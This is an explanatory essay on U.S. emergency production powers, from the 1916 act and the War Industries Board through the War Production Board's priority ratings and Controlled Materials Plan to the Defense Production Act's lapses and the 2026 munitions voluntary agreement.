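# Emergency Legal Powers for Rapid Industrial Buildout, from the War Production Board to the Defense Production Act

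## What emergency production powers are and where they come from

Emergency production powers are legal authorities that let a government override ordinary contracts, property rights or reviews so that industry makes needed goods sooner. Governments have used them mostly in wartime to produce ships, aircraft and shells, and the steel and machine tools needed to make them. The main U.S. source of these powers today is the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950. Under it, the president can direct private firms to fill defense orders first and can help pay for new capacity. Congress wrote the act for the Korean War, and presidents have since applied it to missiles, hurricane repairs, ventilators and baby formula.

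### Why speed takes law as well as money

A government that wants weapons quickly can often get them by offering high prices, but not when suppliers are already committed to other customers. A forge with eighteen months of orders cannot put a new buyer first without breaking its contracts and risking lawsuits. Public programs can also end up bidding against each other, as when a shipyard and a tank plant need the same steel plate. A statute can require the forge to fill the defense order first and protect it from the damages it would otherwise owe for delaying other orders.

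Money has similar limits elsewhere. The owner of the only good site beside a rail line and a power station can refuse to sell or hold out for a higher price. Hiring more consultants doesn't remove any of the fixed steps or comment periods in an environmental review. Workers choose their employers, so a plant that raises wages to hire more of them may just be taking them from another war plant nearby.

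A rapid buildout therefore involves several tasks, each with its own legal obstacles. Someone must have the authority to decide what the country will build and which other uses give way. The plants need materials and financing, and each needs a site, a building permit and workers. There must also be a way to compel firms that refuse to take part. These tasks overlap in time, and a failure in one can hold up the others. For example, a plant that has its loan, steel and workforce ready still can't be built without land.

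Two kinds of delay run through every task. *Legal lag* is the time from the event that prompts a government to act until a binding order reaches a firm, owner or worker. *Physical lag* is the time from that order until goods come off the line in quantity. The ventilators of 2020 make a short example. President Trump declared a national emergency over COVID-19 on March 13. Levin (2025), in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, testimony by an analyst at Congress's own research service, describes what followed in April: a $489.4 million contract, placed under the DPA, for General Motors to make 30,000 ventilators. The health department announced it on April 8, so the legal lag was under four weeks. GM delivered the last machines around the end of August, nearly five months later. (The split is a little too clean, since GM had started preparing with the ventilator maker Ventec before any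 order bound it. It was also an easy case, because Ventec already had a working design.)

Emergency powers mostly shorten legal delays. They can also shorten physical delays, but only by redirecting resources such as machine tools, metal and people. They cannot speed up physical processes such as the cooling of a casting. If AI systems cut the time it takes to design a weapon, legal and physical delays will make up a larger share of the total wait.

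### From the 1916 act to Korea

Congress assembled the American powers piece by piece, usually with a particular war in view.

- **National Defense Act of 1916.** In war, or when war was imminent, the president could place orders that a firm had to fill ahead of all others. If the firm refused, he could seize its plant.
- **The 1940 provisions.** An act of June 28 gave Army and Navy contracts priority over private and export orders. The Selective Training and Service Act of September 16, better known for the peacetime draft, let the president seize plants whose owners would not take defense orders.
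- **First War Powers Act, December 18, 1941.** Eleven days after Pearl Harbor, Congress allowed the president to reorganize executive agencies and to make war contracts without the usual procurement rules.
- **Second War Powers Act, March 27, 1942.** Congress widened the priorities power well beyond military contracts, added criminal penalties and extended allocation, the rationing of scarce supplies by government decision, from materials to facilities. It also made it quicker to take land.
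- **Defense Production Act, September 8, 1950.** Most of the wartime powers had expired by the time North Korea invaded the South on June 25, 1950, and President Truman had to ask Congress for new ones. He signed the DPA 75 days after the invasion.

The DPA draws heavily on its predecessors. The wording of its allocation clause, which Levin reproduces, is almost identical to that of the 1942 law. The clause lets the president distribute materials, facilities and services "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he judges necessary for national defense.

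The 1940 provisions are the exception in this list and probably the most instructive about peacetime powers. Congress passed them more than a year before the United States entered the war. France had just fallen, so this was not an ordinary peacetime, but lawmakers did accept compulsory orders and plant seizure without a declaration of war.

### Seven titles, of which three remain

The DPA of 1950 was a seven-title plan for running a partly mobilized economy. Four of the titles ended in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group.

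| Title | Subject in 1950 | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Priorities and allocations | In force, subject to renewal |
| II | Requisition of property | Lapsed in 1953 |
| III | Loans, purchases and other aid to expand capacity and supply | In force, subject to renewal |
| IV | Price and wage ceilings | Lapsed in 1953 |
| V | Settlement of labor disputes | Lapsed in 1953 |
| VI | Control of consumer and real estate credit | Lapsed in 1953 |
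| VII | General provisions | In force, mostly subject to renewal |

The act controlled mortgage lending because heavy arms spending, on top of normal civilian purchases of cars and houses, was expected to drive up prices for everyone, including the government. Ceilings on prices and wages limited the increases directly, while limits on lending reduced civilian demand for steel and lumber that arms production also needed. Title V dealt with strikes, and Title II let the government take equipment or materials it could not otherwise get. Congress let all of these powers lapse as the Korean War ended.

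Title I contains the compulsory powers that remain in the Defense Production Act. The president can require a firm to accept an order that he deems "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" and to perform it before any other. The government usually does this by giving the order a priority rating, which puts it ahead of unrated orders. Levin notes that the government can also rate an order between two private companies, such as a prime contractor and its subcontractor. Title I excludes employment contracts, so this power does not apply to workers as it does to materials such as steel.

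Title III authorizes loans, loan guarantees, purchases and purchase commitments to support firms in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia. Title VII contains the act's definitions and its expiry clause. It also lets the president subpoena information from companies and approve voluntary agreements among firms, which then have a defense if their cooperation would otherwise break antitrust law. The same title lets the government train a reserve of business executives and call them into federal posts in an emergency.

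For a buildout, the surviving act gives a government strong powers over supply and finance and some power to compel. The government has to rely mostly on other statutes for land, environmental reviews and the assignment of workers.

Although the powers shrank after 1953, they now serve more purposes. In 1950 "national defense" meant the operations of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies concerned with defense. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress added emergency preparedness to the definition in 1994, the protection and restoration of infrastructure in 2003, and homeland security in 2009. The definition now also covers energy production and space.

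Use of the Defense Production Act (DPA) has been uneven. Levin found that the government used it heavily from 1950 to 1953 and apparently never invoked Title III from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. The Defense Department reported four active Title III projects in 1994, 37 in 2013 and 56 in 2024. The Federal Emergency Management Agency issued 515 rated orders and contracts in about three months after the 2017 hurricanes. Congress put roughly $952 million into the act's fund from fiscal 2010 to 2019. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) gives a total of at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities in the years since, though $10 billion came from a single pandemic law.

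Critics see this as drift. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) calls the act a general-purpose tool of presidential intervention in the economy, which both parties have used to subsidize favored industries. This criticism is reasonable when the act is used for solar panels or natural gas, but it hardly applies to weapons, because military production has been at the center of the definition since 1950.

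### An act that keeps expiring

Most of the DPA has always had an expiration date. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records that Congress has renewed the act's provisions at least 53 times. Expiration dates give Congress a regular chance to amend the act or bargain over it, but they also mean that the powers can lapse for reasons unrelated to defense.

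A few sections are exempt from the act's expiration clause: the bar on using the act for wage or price controls without Congress's consent, the protection from liability for firms that obey a DPA order, the voluntary agreements, and the review of foreign investments. Contracts and guarantees already made under the act also survive its expiry. A lapse ends the government's ability to issue new compulsory orders and make new financial commitments under Titles I and III.

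The DPA lapsed in October 1990, while American forces were gathering in Saudi Arabia after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and stayed lapsed through the Gulf War until August 1991. In January 1991, days before the air campaign began, President George H. W. Bush signed Executive Order 12742, which based priority orders on older statutes, including later versions of the 1916 and 1940 provisions. Congress later renewed the DPA retroactively to cover the gap. During the lapse, the government still had some powers, but it relied on laws that most contractors had never had to think about, and it lacked Title III.

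The act next lapsed on September 30, 2025, as a result of a budget fight that also let federal funding run out. President Trump signed a law reviving both on November 12. The funding gap lasted 42 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025). The law extended the DPA only until January 30, 2026, and the annual defense authorization act then extended it to September 30, 2026. Trump signed the authorization act on December 18, 2025, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law* (2025).

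The current expiration date, December 11, 2026, comes from another stopgap. A clause in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), drafted in August, substituted it for September 30. The funding measure passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and became law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Renewals had been getting longer before this run of short extensions. The 2014 renewal lasted five years and the 2019 renewal lasted six.

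In early December 2026 the act was days from expiring again. Congress was considering a longer renewal but had not enacted one. In July the House had narrowly passed its annual defense bill with a DPA reauthorization through 2031, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. A separate House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would also extend the law to 2031 but put new limits on Title I. It cleared committee 41 to 0 in April, and by mid-August had no companion bill in the Senate.

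In the near term, Congress was more likely to extend the DPA through another stopgap funding bill. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quoted a Republican senator who expected temporary funding to run into February or March. Such a bill extends the DPA only if it includes a provision to do so, since funding an agency does not renew the statutes it uses.

### Three legal forms

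Expiry matters because it can move a power from one legal form to another, and some forms leave more legal delay than others.

A *standing statute* is already in force before an emergency begins. Title I of the Defense Production Act is the main American example. The president can use it without a declaration of war or emergency and needs only to judge that an order serves the national defense. The legal lag can be as short as the time it takes officials to choose a firm and write the order. That speed is possible only if Congress has kept the statute in force and the offices and regulations to run it already exist.

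*Powers unlocked by a declared emergency* also exist in advance, but can't be used until someone formally declares an emergency. The 1916 act worked roughly this way, since its compulsory orders required war or the imminent threat of it. Similarly, the president can waive some of the findings and notices to Congress that Title III requires during a declared national emergency. A declaration takes only a signature, so it adds little delay. The difficulty is political and sometimes legal, because a president has to claim that an emergency exists and opponents can dispute it.

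*An act passed for the occasion* can create powers that no standing law provides, and it carries fresh consent from the legislature. How quickly it passes depends almost entirely on the shock that prompts it. Congress passed one eleven days after Pearl Harbor. The DPA also began this way and took 75 days, with war already under way in Korea; repeated renewal has since made it a standing statute. In the autumn of 2025, with no attack to respond to, Congress took six weeks to restore an existing law that needed only a new expiration date.

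In practice, governments mix the forms. During the pandemic, the Trump and Biden administrations used the standing DPA under a declared emergency, and Congress added the $10 billion in a law written for the purpose. New funding from Congress is hard to avoid in any large buildout because, although the government can quickly reorder a factory's work under Title I, lending under Title III depends on money that Congress has already appropriated.

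## Creating a body with the power to decide

A law that puts defense orders ahead of civilian ones leaves open which defense order comes first. If the Army and the Navy both have compulsory orders at the same forge, someone has to rank them against each other and against orders for the locomotives that will haul the steel. In both world wars, the United States took longer to create a body that could make such rankings than to pass the underlying laws.

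The decision can be organized through coordination by consent or command by law. Under consent, officials and company executives compare needs and agree on a schedule, but a firm or military department that dislikes the schedule can ignore it. Under command, one official issues a ranking that binds buyers and sellers. Consent is easier to set up and makes better use of what firms know about their own plants. It works worst when shortages are severe, because every agreement then requires somebody to give something up. In practice the two methods overlap, since officials still bargain with large firms when they have legal powers and can threaten to seek those powers when they don't.

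### The War Industries Board

The United States did some planning before it entered the First World War. Starting in 1915, a naval committee ran a partial census of the country's factories. In 1916 Congress created the Council of National Defense, a group of six cabinet secretaries who were to study industry and coordinate it if war came. The National Defense Act of the same year let President Wilson place orders that firms had to fill. This gave him a good deal of legal power over individual firms, but he had no office that could rank the Army's orders against the Navy's.

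The first attempt to create a body with the power to decide was the General Munitions Board, which began meeting on April 4, 1917, two days before the United States entered the war. It could not make the Army or the Navy comply. According to Benjamin Beede's encyclopedia article *War Industries Board* (1914-1918-online, 2014), parts of the Army kept competing with the Navy and with each other for the same raw materials and finished goods. Some politicians wanted a Ministry of Munitions on the British model, but on July 28 President Wilson set up a weaker body, the War Industries Board, inside the Council of National Defense.

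The new board had no statute of its own and operated under executive orders and improvised arrangements. Secretary of War Newton Baker, who thought the existing departments could run the war, had opposed creating it. He backed the Army's supply bureaus in their disputes with the board, and the services continued to set their own priorities. The first chairman, Frank Scott, broke down under the strain. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the second, railroad president Daniel Willard, soon resigned because he thought the board lacked authority.

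The system nearly broke down in the winter of 1917–18. Freight for the Atlantic ports arrived faster than ships could take it, loaded cars blocked the eastern railroads, and coal could not get through. The government took over the railroads at the end of December. In January the Fuel Administration ordered most factories east of the Mississippi to close for five days to save coal. Severe weather was partly to blame, as was the habit of placing orders in the crowded Northeast without checking whether the railroads could carry the goods. Senators again began pressing for a munitions ministry.

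Wilson responded on March 4, 1918, by making Bernard Baruch chairman and giving him wider powers. Baruch was a Wall Street financier who already handled raw materials for the board. In May, Congress passed the Overman Act, which let the president rearrange executive agencies for the duration of the war, and Wilson used it to make the board independent of the Council. The armistice came on November 11, eight months after Baruch's appointment.

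Baruch's power came mainly from his control of priorities. A manufacturer that refused war work could lose the materials for its other products. But Beede's article describes Baruch negotiating with the steel and automobile industries, because they were too large and necessary for him to simply give them orders. He also still lacked full control over the military buyers.

### What American factories delivered

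Very little American-made heavy equipment saw combat. When war was declared, the Army had about 900 field guns, enough for the 500,000-man force prewar planners had imagined, but it ended up raising nearly four million men. In June 1917 the War Department decided to keep its own guns for training and equip the first divisions in France with French and British ones. The Allies received steel, copper and other raw materials in return, according to *LET’S LOOK AT THE RECORD*, USGenNet's reproduction of the official summary.

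| American forces in France, to November 11, 1918 | Total | American-made |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pieces of artillery received | 3,499 | 477 |
| Pieces of artillery used on the firing line | 2,251 | 130 |
| Artillery rounds fired, including training | 8,116,000 | 208,327 |

Only 8,400 of those American-made rounds were fired in battle. About a quarter of the planes sent to the front for American airmen were American-built. The United States had completed just 64 light tanks by the armistice, and its troops fought in 227 supplied by the French.

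These figures understate the industrial effort. Factories had completed 1,642 artillery pieces for the Army before the armistice, far more than had crossed the Atlantic, and over 3,000 by April 1919. Monthly output of artillery ammunition passed three million rounds in October 1918. The 1917 decision to buy abroad also made a low American share inevitable at first. General Pershing held the finished new Browning machine guns back from battle until September 1918 because he feared that the Germans would capture one and copy it before he had enough of them to make a difference.

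Contemporaries judged the aircraft program most harshly. A later history reproduced by All World Wars disputes its reputation as the great industrial fiasco of the war. It argues that the country started in 1917 with almost no knowledge of how to build military aircraft, which suggests a different cause of delay from the one Wilson's critics had in mind.

### Weak authority or unready plants?

Not every kind of weapon was late, even though all of them went through the same disorganized system in 1917. This suggests that the lack of anyone in charge, which critics blamed for the delays, was not the main cause.

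The Army got rifles quickly because several American plants were just finishing large orders of Enfields for Britain. It adapted the Enfield to its own ammunition and had the first ones in August 1917, four months after the United States entered the war. Smokeless powder also came quickly, partly because the British had paid for plants. American powder output from April 1917 to the armistice roughly equaled that of Britain and France combined.

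Machine guns took longer. The Army tested John Browning's designs in May 1917, and the first light Brownings came off the line in February 1918 and the first heavy ones in April. Artillery took longer still because it needed large forgings and recoil mechanisms that few American shops had ever made, and the French 75-millimeter gun required new factories. Weapons with readier plants and designs arrived sooner. The War Industries Board was equally weak for all of them, so its weakness does not explain the differences in timing.

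A comparison with Britain points the same way. In its first 20 months of war the United States made more heavy artillery and more shells than Britain had in *its* first 20 months, though less light artillery. Britain had set up its Ministry of Munitions about ten months in. (The comparison flatters the Americans somewhat, since they could copy Allied designs and already had the plants that Allied orders had paid for.)

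The economic historian Hugh Rockoff goes further in *Until it's Over, Over There*, arguing that the economy transformed mainly in response to financial incentives and that the board's priorities system probably came too late to have much effect. The timing supports his second point, since a gun that left the factory in September 1918 usually depended on tools and forgings ordered well before Baruch took over.

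Some evidence still supports the critics, mostly cases where the output of one part did not match the output of another. Factories made artillery components in the wrong proportions for most of the war, and after the armistice they completed hundreds of guns by making a single missing component. Chemical plants made poison gas faster than other plants made shells to hold it, so by the summer of 1918 the Army was selling surplus gas to the Allies. Fixing either problem required someone who could see the whole program and move capacity from one part of it to another; better tooling would not have been enough.

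The historian Robert Cuff doubted that the board ever had that kind of control. 1914-1918-online's *Organization of War Economies* describes his work as a study of the "gap between the rhetoric and reality" of the wartime agencies, whose administrators sometimes exaggerated their influence. If Cuff is right, the reorganization of March 1918 was less of a break than Baruch's later reputation suggests. Paul Koistinen's *Mobilizing for Modern War* (1997), which StrategyPage's *Book Review* describes as an account of efforts that nearly failed, puts more of the blame on the War Department. The department's separate supply bureaus could not state their combined needs and resisted outsiders who tried to do it for them. On Koistinen's reading, a powerful board in July 1917 would have lacked the information it needed to rank anything.

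Weapons seem to have been delayed mostly because plants and designs were not ready, while weak authority explains much of the waste during that time. The two causes overlap in the case of the improved 3-inch guns, which the Army ordered in September 1916 and then changed in caliber in 1917 so that they could fire French ammunition. A body able to settle such questions before the war might have saved months that no board created after April 1917 could recover.

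### From an advisory commission to the War Production Board

Roosevelt began earlier and moved in smaller steps. In August 1939 his administration convened a War Resources Board to review mobilization plans, but he let it lapse within months. After Germany attacked France and the Low Countries on May 10, 1940, he revived the advisory commission of the old Council of National Defense. The 1916 law still allowed this, so he did not have to ask Congress. The commission had seven members and no chairman. It could advise and persuade, but the Army and Navy still signed the contracts.

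The Office of Production Management followed in January 1941 with two heads, William Knudsen of General Motors and the union leader Sidney Hillman. It struggled to decide, without a clear mandate, how much steel and aluminum should go to the American services, to Britain and later the Soviet Union, and to civilians. On August 28, 1941, Roosevelt gave that decision to a new Supply Priorities and Allocations Board under Vice President Henry Wallace.

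The new board had more senior members and a muddled chain of command. Leon Henderson, for example, worked under Knudsen in the production office but was his equal on the board. The board did make some real decisions, including sending more aid to the Soviet Union over the production office's opposition. On January 16, 1942, forty days after Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt replaced both bodies with the War Production Board and gave its authority to a single chairman, Donald Nelson, a former Sears, Roebuck executive.

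| Starting event | Authority that followed | Time between |
| --- | --- | --- |
| U.S. entry into the war, April 6, 1917 | Baruch heads a stronger War Industries Board, March 4, 1918 | 11 months |
| U.S. entry into the war, April 6, 1917 | The board becomes independent, late May 1918 | Almost 14 months |
| German attack in the west, May 10, 1940 | War Production Board, January 16, 1942 | 20 months |
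| Pearl Harbor, December 7, 1941 | War Production Board, January 16, 1942 | 40 days |

The comparison depends heavily on the starting event. Counted from Pearl Harbor, the second mobilization looks about eight times as fast as the first, but Roosevelt had spent the previous twenty months working through weaker versions of the same agency. None of these intervals measures the whole legal lag. The armed services placed binding orders throughout, but firms lacked a reliable ruling on which to fill first.

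The argument over who decided continued after Nelson's appointment. He had the authority to direct war procurement, but he left the contracting to the Army and Navy, whose officers knew the weapons. He could then restrain the services mainly by refusing them materials, a power described in the next section. Robert Patterson, who ran the Army's purchasing as under secretary of war, wanted civilian needs ranked lower because he thought military supplies would decide the war. But war production depended on some civilian goods. A shortage of railroad freight cars, for example, could delay tanks just as a shortage of armor plate could. Patterson usually won, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson complained of Nelson's "inability to take charge."

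By February 1943 Roosevelt was ready to replace Nelson with Baruch, but his adviser Harry Hopkins talked him out of it. In May Roosevelt created the Office of War Mobilization to settle disputes from above. According to the history chapter *Industrial Mobilization*, the country took 45 months to complete its mobilization machinery, from the War Resources Board of August 1939 to the Office of War Mobilization. The chapter treats the delay as a serious inefficiency and argues that output, though impressive at its peak in late 1943, could have been higher. Five million Americans were still unemployed at the end of 1941, which suggests that there was capacity the country could have used sooner.

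Yet production grew enormously while the agencies quarreled. Annual output of military aircraft rose from about 6,000 in 1940 to 85,000 in 1943, and many of the factories that built them were under construction before Nelson had any power. Mark Wilson, in *Destructive Creation* (2016), emphasizes the plants that the government paid for and owned, and the officers and civil servants who managed the buying, and he argues that business leaders later took too much of the credit. Koistinen, in his work on the Second World War, sees an alliance between the military and large corporations that repeatedly prevailed over the civilian agencies. In both accounts, the War Production Board had less control than its legal powers imply. The experience suggests that a government in a hurry should start building plants before it settles the dispute over authority, and accept that some of them will later compete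 for the same steel.

### Voluntary agreements and the munitions memorandum of 2026

Even when firms consent to cooperate, competitors who meet to divide up work and compare capacity may be breaking antitrust law, whatever their motives. Beede notes that in 1917 many firms were willing to cooperate on war orders but wary of doing so after decades of official hostility to trusts.

The antitrust defense for voluntary agreements under Title VII of the DPA is meant to remove that worry. It covers only what companies do to develop or carry out an agreement. The Pentagon had two such agreements when the munitions effort began. The Civil Reserve Air Fleet gives it access to commercial aircraft in an emergency, and a similar sealift agreement covers merchant ships, whose owners get priority for military cargoes in peacetime, according to Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2026).

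An agreement takes several steps:

1. The president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs, and can delegate the authority to a department.
2. The department consults the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission, and needs the Attorney General's approval before it approaches industry.
3. It issues procedural rules and holds a public meeting to develop the agreement, with at least seven days' notice.
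4. The Justice Department must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably do the job. The agreement can take effect once that finding is published.

The Energy Department's recent experience shows how long this takes. Its nuclear office announced a public meeting on October 15, 2025, in the Department of Energy's *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (2025). The DPA had lapsed two weeks earlier, but the work continued because voluntary agreements are exempt from expiry. The Justice Department published the finding that gave legal clearance before the end of the year, less than three months after the meeting notice, in a notice reproduced by FR Tracker. By April 2026, about six months after the meeting notice, the Energy Department was inviting the public to hear about approved action plans, according to PRIA's *DOE Announces Hybrid Meeting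 on Defense Production Act Consortium Progress* (2026).

Munitions took longer to reach even the first step. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon's head of industrial base policy, said in June 2026 that he had started on a voluntary agreement when he arrived the previous September and that it had taken nine months "to make this work." President Trump signed the finding on June 11. The finding, published in the Federal Register (2026), cites limited production capacity, fragile supply chains and parts with long lead times. In it, Trump also gave Secretary of War Pete Hegseth the authority to make agreements, subject to the consultation and approval in the second step.

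Cadenazzi wanted suppliers to be able to "essentially collude," Roque (2026) reported in *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*. He had in mind discussions of rocket motors, electronics and ammonium perchlorate, the oxidizer in solid rocket fuel, and later perhaps tires. Edwards (2026), in *Michael Cadenazzi*, adds workforce training and parts certification. These subjects are well chosen, because several missile makers can depend on one small supplier without knowing how much the others plan to order. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*, lists solid rocket motors, igniters and guidance systems among the most constrained components.

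The memorandum did not order any missiles or compel any firm to make them. On the day it became public, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Taps Defense Act to Boost Stockpiles Worn by Iran War* (2026) noted that it was unclear what the agreements would add to the administration's existing dealings with contractors such as Lockheed Martin. They would most likely add better information about shared bottlenecks further down the supply chain. If two missile programs need the same rocket motor, an agreement can reveal the conflict early, but someone with authority still has to decide which program waits.

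The public steps that followed were mostly more requests for information. In August the Pentagon gave defense companies 21 days to submit plans for faster production (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon gives industry 21 days to submit plans for ‘significantly faster’ weapons*). The companies' figures were still private on September 21, nearly four weeks after the deadline (Oliverio, 2026, *The Pentagon asked industry how fast it could make more weapons*). In mid-November, five months after Trump's finding, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers, listed by Newsroom America, to find out what was limiting the use of 3D printing in defense production.

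## Directing materials and orders to war production

When two missile programs need the same rocket motor, the government usually decides which one waits by giving the other a higher priority rating. A rating changes which customer a supplier serves first, but it doesn't add material or capacity. Officials can issue one with little effort because the supplier has to rearrange its own schedule. In 1941 and 1942, American officials issued so many ratings that the priority system broke down.

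### How ratings lost their force

The government began rating special military orders in the summer of 1940 and extended the system in March 1941. According to *Defensive War*, part of the federal Budget Bureau's history of the wartime administration, the ratings were at first A, B and C, each with ten subdivisions. Suppliers filled A-1 orders before A-2 orders, and so on.

Priority ratings work as long as few orders carry the top rating. Suppose a mill can roll 100 tons of steel a month and has A-1 orders for 30 tons. It fills those first, and its other customers wait a little longer. If the A-1 orders grow to 150 tons, a third of them have to wait, and the mill can't use the rating to choose which third. Officials can create a higher grade for the most urgent 40 tons, but those running other programs will soon want that grade too.

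Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, explain why the inflation of priority ratings was hard to stop. Nobody could blame an official for a late project if he had given it an A-1 rating, so the safe course was to rate every contract A-1. Prime contractors could also rate their orders to suppliers, and they too tended to choose the highest rating. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j. It later added AA and AAA ratings above them. Under *Priorities Regulation No. 1, Amendment No. 3*, A-1-a orders, once the highest rated, ranked below AAA and the whole AA series.

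Pearl Harbor made the problem much worse. Congress appropriated almost $100 billion in six months, and in the first half of 1942 the procurement agencies placed over $100 billion in contracts, more than the whole economy had produced in its best previous year. At the War Production Board, Nelson did not want to disrupt a working system, so he let the Army-Navy Munitions Board rate all military orders. Manufacturers who needed other ratings had to apply to Washington, which received as many as 130,000 applications a week in June 1942.

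Nelson's board also had a Requirements Committee, which divided scarce materials among programs every quarter. But the officials who issued ratings did not keep within the committee's totals, and the ratings had no expiry date. People began to call a high rating a "hunting license," since it let a contractor go looking for steel that might not exist. According to *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the Budget Bureau history, scores and perhaps hundreds of production lines stopped briefly in the summer and fall of 1942 because materials had run out. Some shipyards were holding steel they could not use for 18 months, while the Navy urgently needed escort vessels.

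The atomic bomb project faced the same inflation of priority ratings. According to an official history by the Manhattan District (1947), the Army organization that ran the project, the project began with an AA-3 rating in July 1942, partly because a higher one might have attracted attention. In early 1943 it needed $5 million of equipment from General Electric, but 80 percent of the company's orders were already rated AA-1. The project got the equipment on time by raising its order to AAA.

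The bomb project as a whole moved up to AA-2X in March 1943 and AA-1 in July 1944, as other construction projects did. The AAA rating stayed effective because the War Production Board normally demanded a detailed justification for each use. Such justifications would have revealed the bomb project's secrets, so the project had special authority to issue AAA ratings and reported each one within 24 hours. From October 1944 to February 1945, the project accounted for 41 percent of AAA ratings by value.

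### Orders that stopped civilian production

A rating puts civilian orders further back in the queue but doesn't stop a factory from making civilian goods with metal it already has. The government therefore issued about 350 limitation orders during the war, restricting or banning the manufacture or use of particular products except on military contracts. It issued about 400 other orders that banned particular uses of scarce materials, such as chrome in car trim or baby carriages. It issued most of each kind in 1942.

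Cars were the largest case of the government halting civilian production. American factories made more than three million in 1941, when the government was only reducing output through quotas. It froze sales of new cars at the start of January 1942, and the new War Production Board then ordered carmakers to stop building them for civilians. The last civilian cars came off the lines in early February, about two months after Pearl Harbor and less than four weeks after Roosevelt created the board. The government rationed the unsold cars to doctors and other essential users, and civilian production did not resume until 1945.

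The legal lag was short because a ban is simple to write and easy to check. Many manufacturers had been reluctant to give up civilian business while it was profitable, but they competed for war contracts once government bans began closing their normal lines.

The physical lag depended on how much the war product resembled the old one. Landon-Lane and Rockoff tested monthly output figures for changes in trend and found that growth sped up in January 1942 for every class of munitions except combat and motor vehicles. They attribute the exception to trucks, which belonged to this class and which the Army could buy from existing civilian lines without waiting for new factories. By contrast, a car plant that switched to aircraft engines needed new tools and had to retrain its workers.

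Some conversions were mistakes. Locomotive plants switched to tanks when the country needed locomotives more, and truck plants switched to airplanes, causing a truck shortage. A limitation order frees factory capacity, but officials still need to know what to make with it.

### The Controlled Materials Plan

The War Production Board first tried to replace the ratings with the Production Requirements Plan, which it made compulsory in June 1942. Each manufacturer reported its orders, its stocks and the metals it needed. The board added up the reports and told each plant how much it could buy. This would have kept total purchases within supply. The board also found large excess inventories through the reports. But makers of parts often did not know which weapons their products went into. Critics also pointed out that a lost form could shut down a plant making a vital part for a bombsight.

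Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had run the Army-Navy Munitions Board, joined the War Production Board in September 1942. Time reported that he had a new plan ready in six weeks. He borrowed from several proposals, including the British system of steel allocation and a scheme by automotive engineers to give contractors warrants for metal. The board announced it as the Controlled Materials Plan on November 2, 1942. The plan took partial effect on April 1, 1943, and full effect on July 1.

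The plan controlled carbon steel, alloy steel, copper and aluminum, on the theory that nearly every weapon needed at least one of these metals and that other supplies would fall into line behind them. It worked as follows:

1. Each claimant agency, such as the War Department or the Maritime Commission, estimated how much of each metal its programs would need. There were seven claimants at first and fourteen by August 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated Methods Distribution Materials and Fabricated Parts* (1943).
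2. The War Production Board compared these requests with the expected supply.
3. The board's Requirements Committee gave each claimant an allotment for the quarter.
4. Each claimant cut its programs to fit.
5. The claimant divided its allotment among its prime contractors. Each share came with an allotment number, which worked as a ration ticket for a particular program and month.
6. Prime contractors passed part of their shares to subcontractors, who did the same with their own suppliers.
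7. The firm that needed the metal sent the allotment number to a mill with its order, and the mill filled it.
8. The mill reported its shipments to the board.

Cheating was a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. Some manufacturers sold common products, often in small quantities, to so many customers that no single claimant could supply their allotments, so these manufacturers could get them directly from the board.

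An allotment differs from a priority rating mainly in having a quantity and a date. An official who gives one contractor more steel can see that he has less left for the others. The figures below, from Landon-Lane and Rockoff, cover the fourth quarter of 1943.

| Metal | Expected supply | Claimants asked for | Board allotted | Claimants passed to contractors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carbon steel (million short tons) | 15.4 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
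| Alloy steel (million short tons) | 2.41 | 2.94 | 2.61 | 2.42 |
| Copper (million pounds) | 345 | 450 | 364 | 331 |
| Copper-base alloys (million pounds) | 1,819 | 2,175 | 1,896 | 1,823 |
| Aluminum (million pounds) | 782 | 803 | 728 | 686 |

The claimant agencies asked for 27 percent more carbon steel than the board expected the mills to make. The board allotted them about 85 percent of their request, which was still more than the expected supply, possibly to keep pressure on the mills. Surprisingly, the last column shows that the agencies did not pass on all the steel they were allotted, and some of what they did pass on was never ordered from a mill.

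### Did the plan come too late?

The Controlled Materials Plan has a high reputation. The journalist Eliot Janeway credited it with the jump in American munitions output from a little over $30 billion in 1942 to almost $60 billion in 1943, and many historians have followed him. Landon-Lane and Rockoff disagree. (Rockoff is similarly skeptical about the priorities system of the First World War.)

Their main evidence is timing, since monthly munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory. Copper production peaked in June 1943, aluminum in October and steel the following March, and each then declined because orders fell. The unused allotments in the table also suggest that metal was no longer very scarce, since contractors rarely leave allotments unused when they can't get the metal any other way. In their statistical tests, only ammunition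 output sped up during 1943, and it did so in February, before the plan began.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff doubt the objection that firms may have changed their behavior after the announcement in November 1942, months before they had to. Manufacturers had seen several plans fail, and *Business Week* put the word "final" in quotation marks when it reported this one. Advance notice of rationing would also have given firms a reason to hoard steel.

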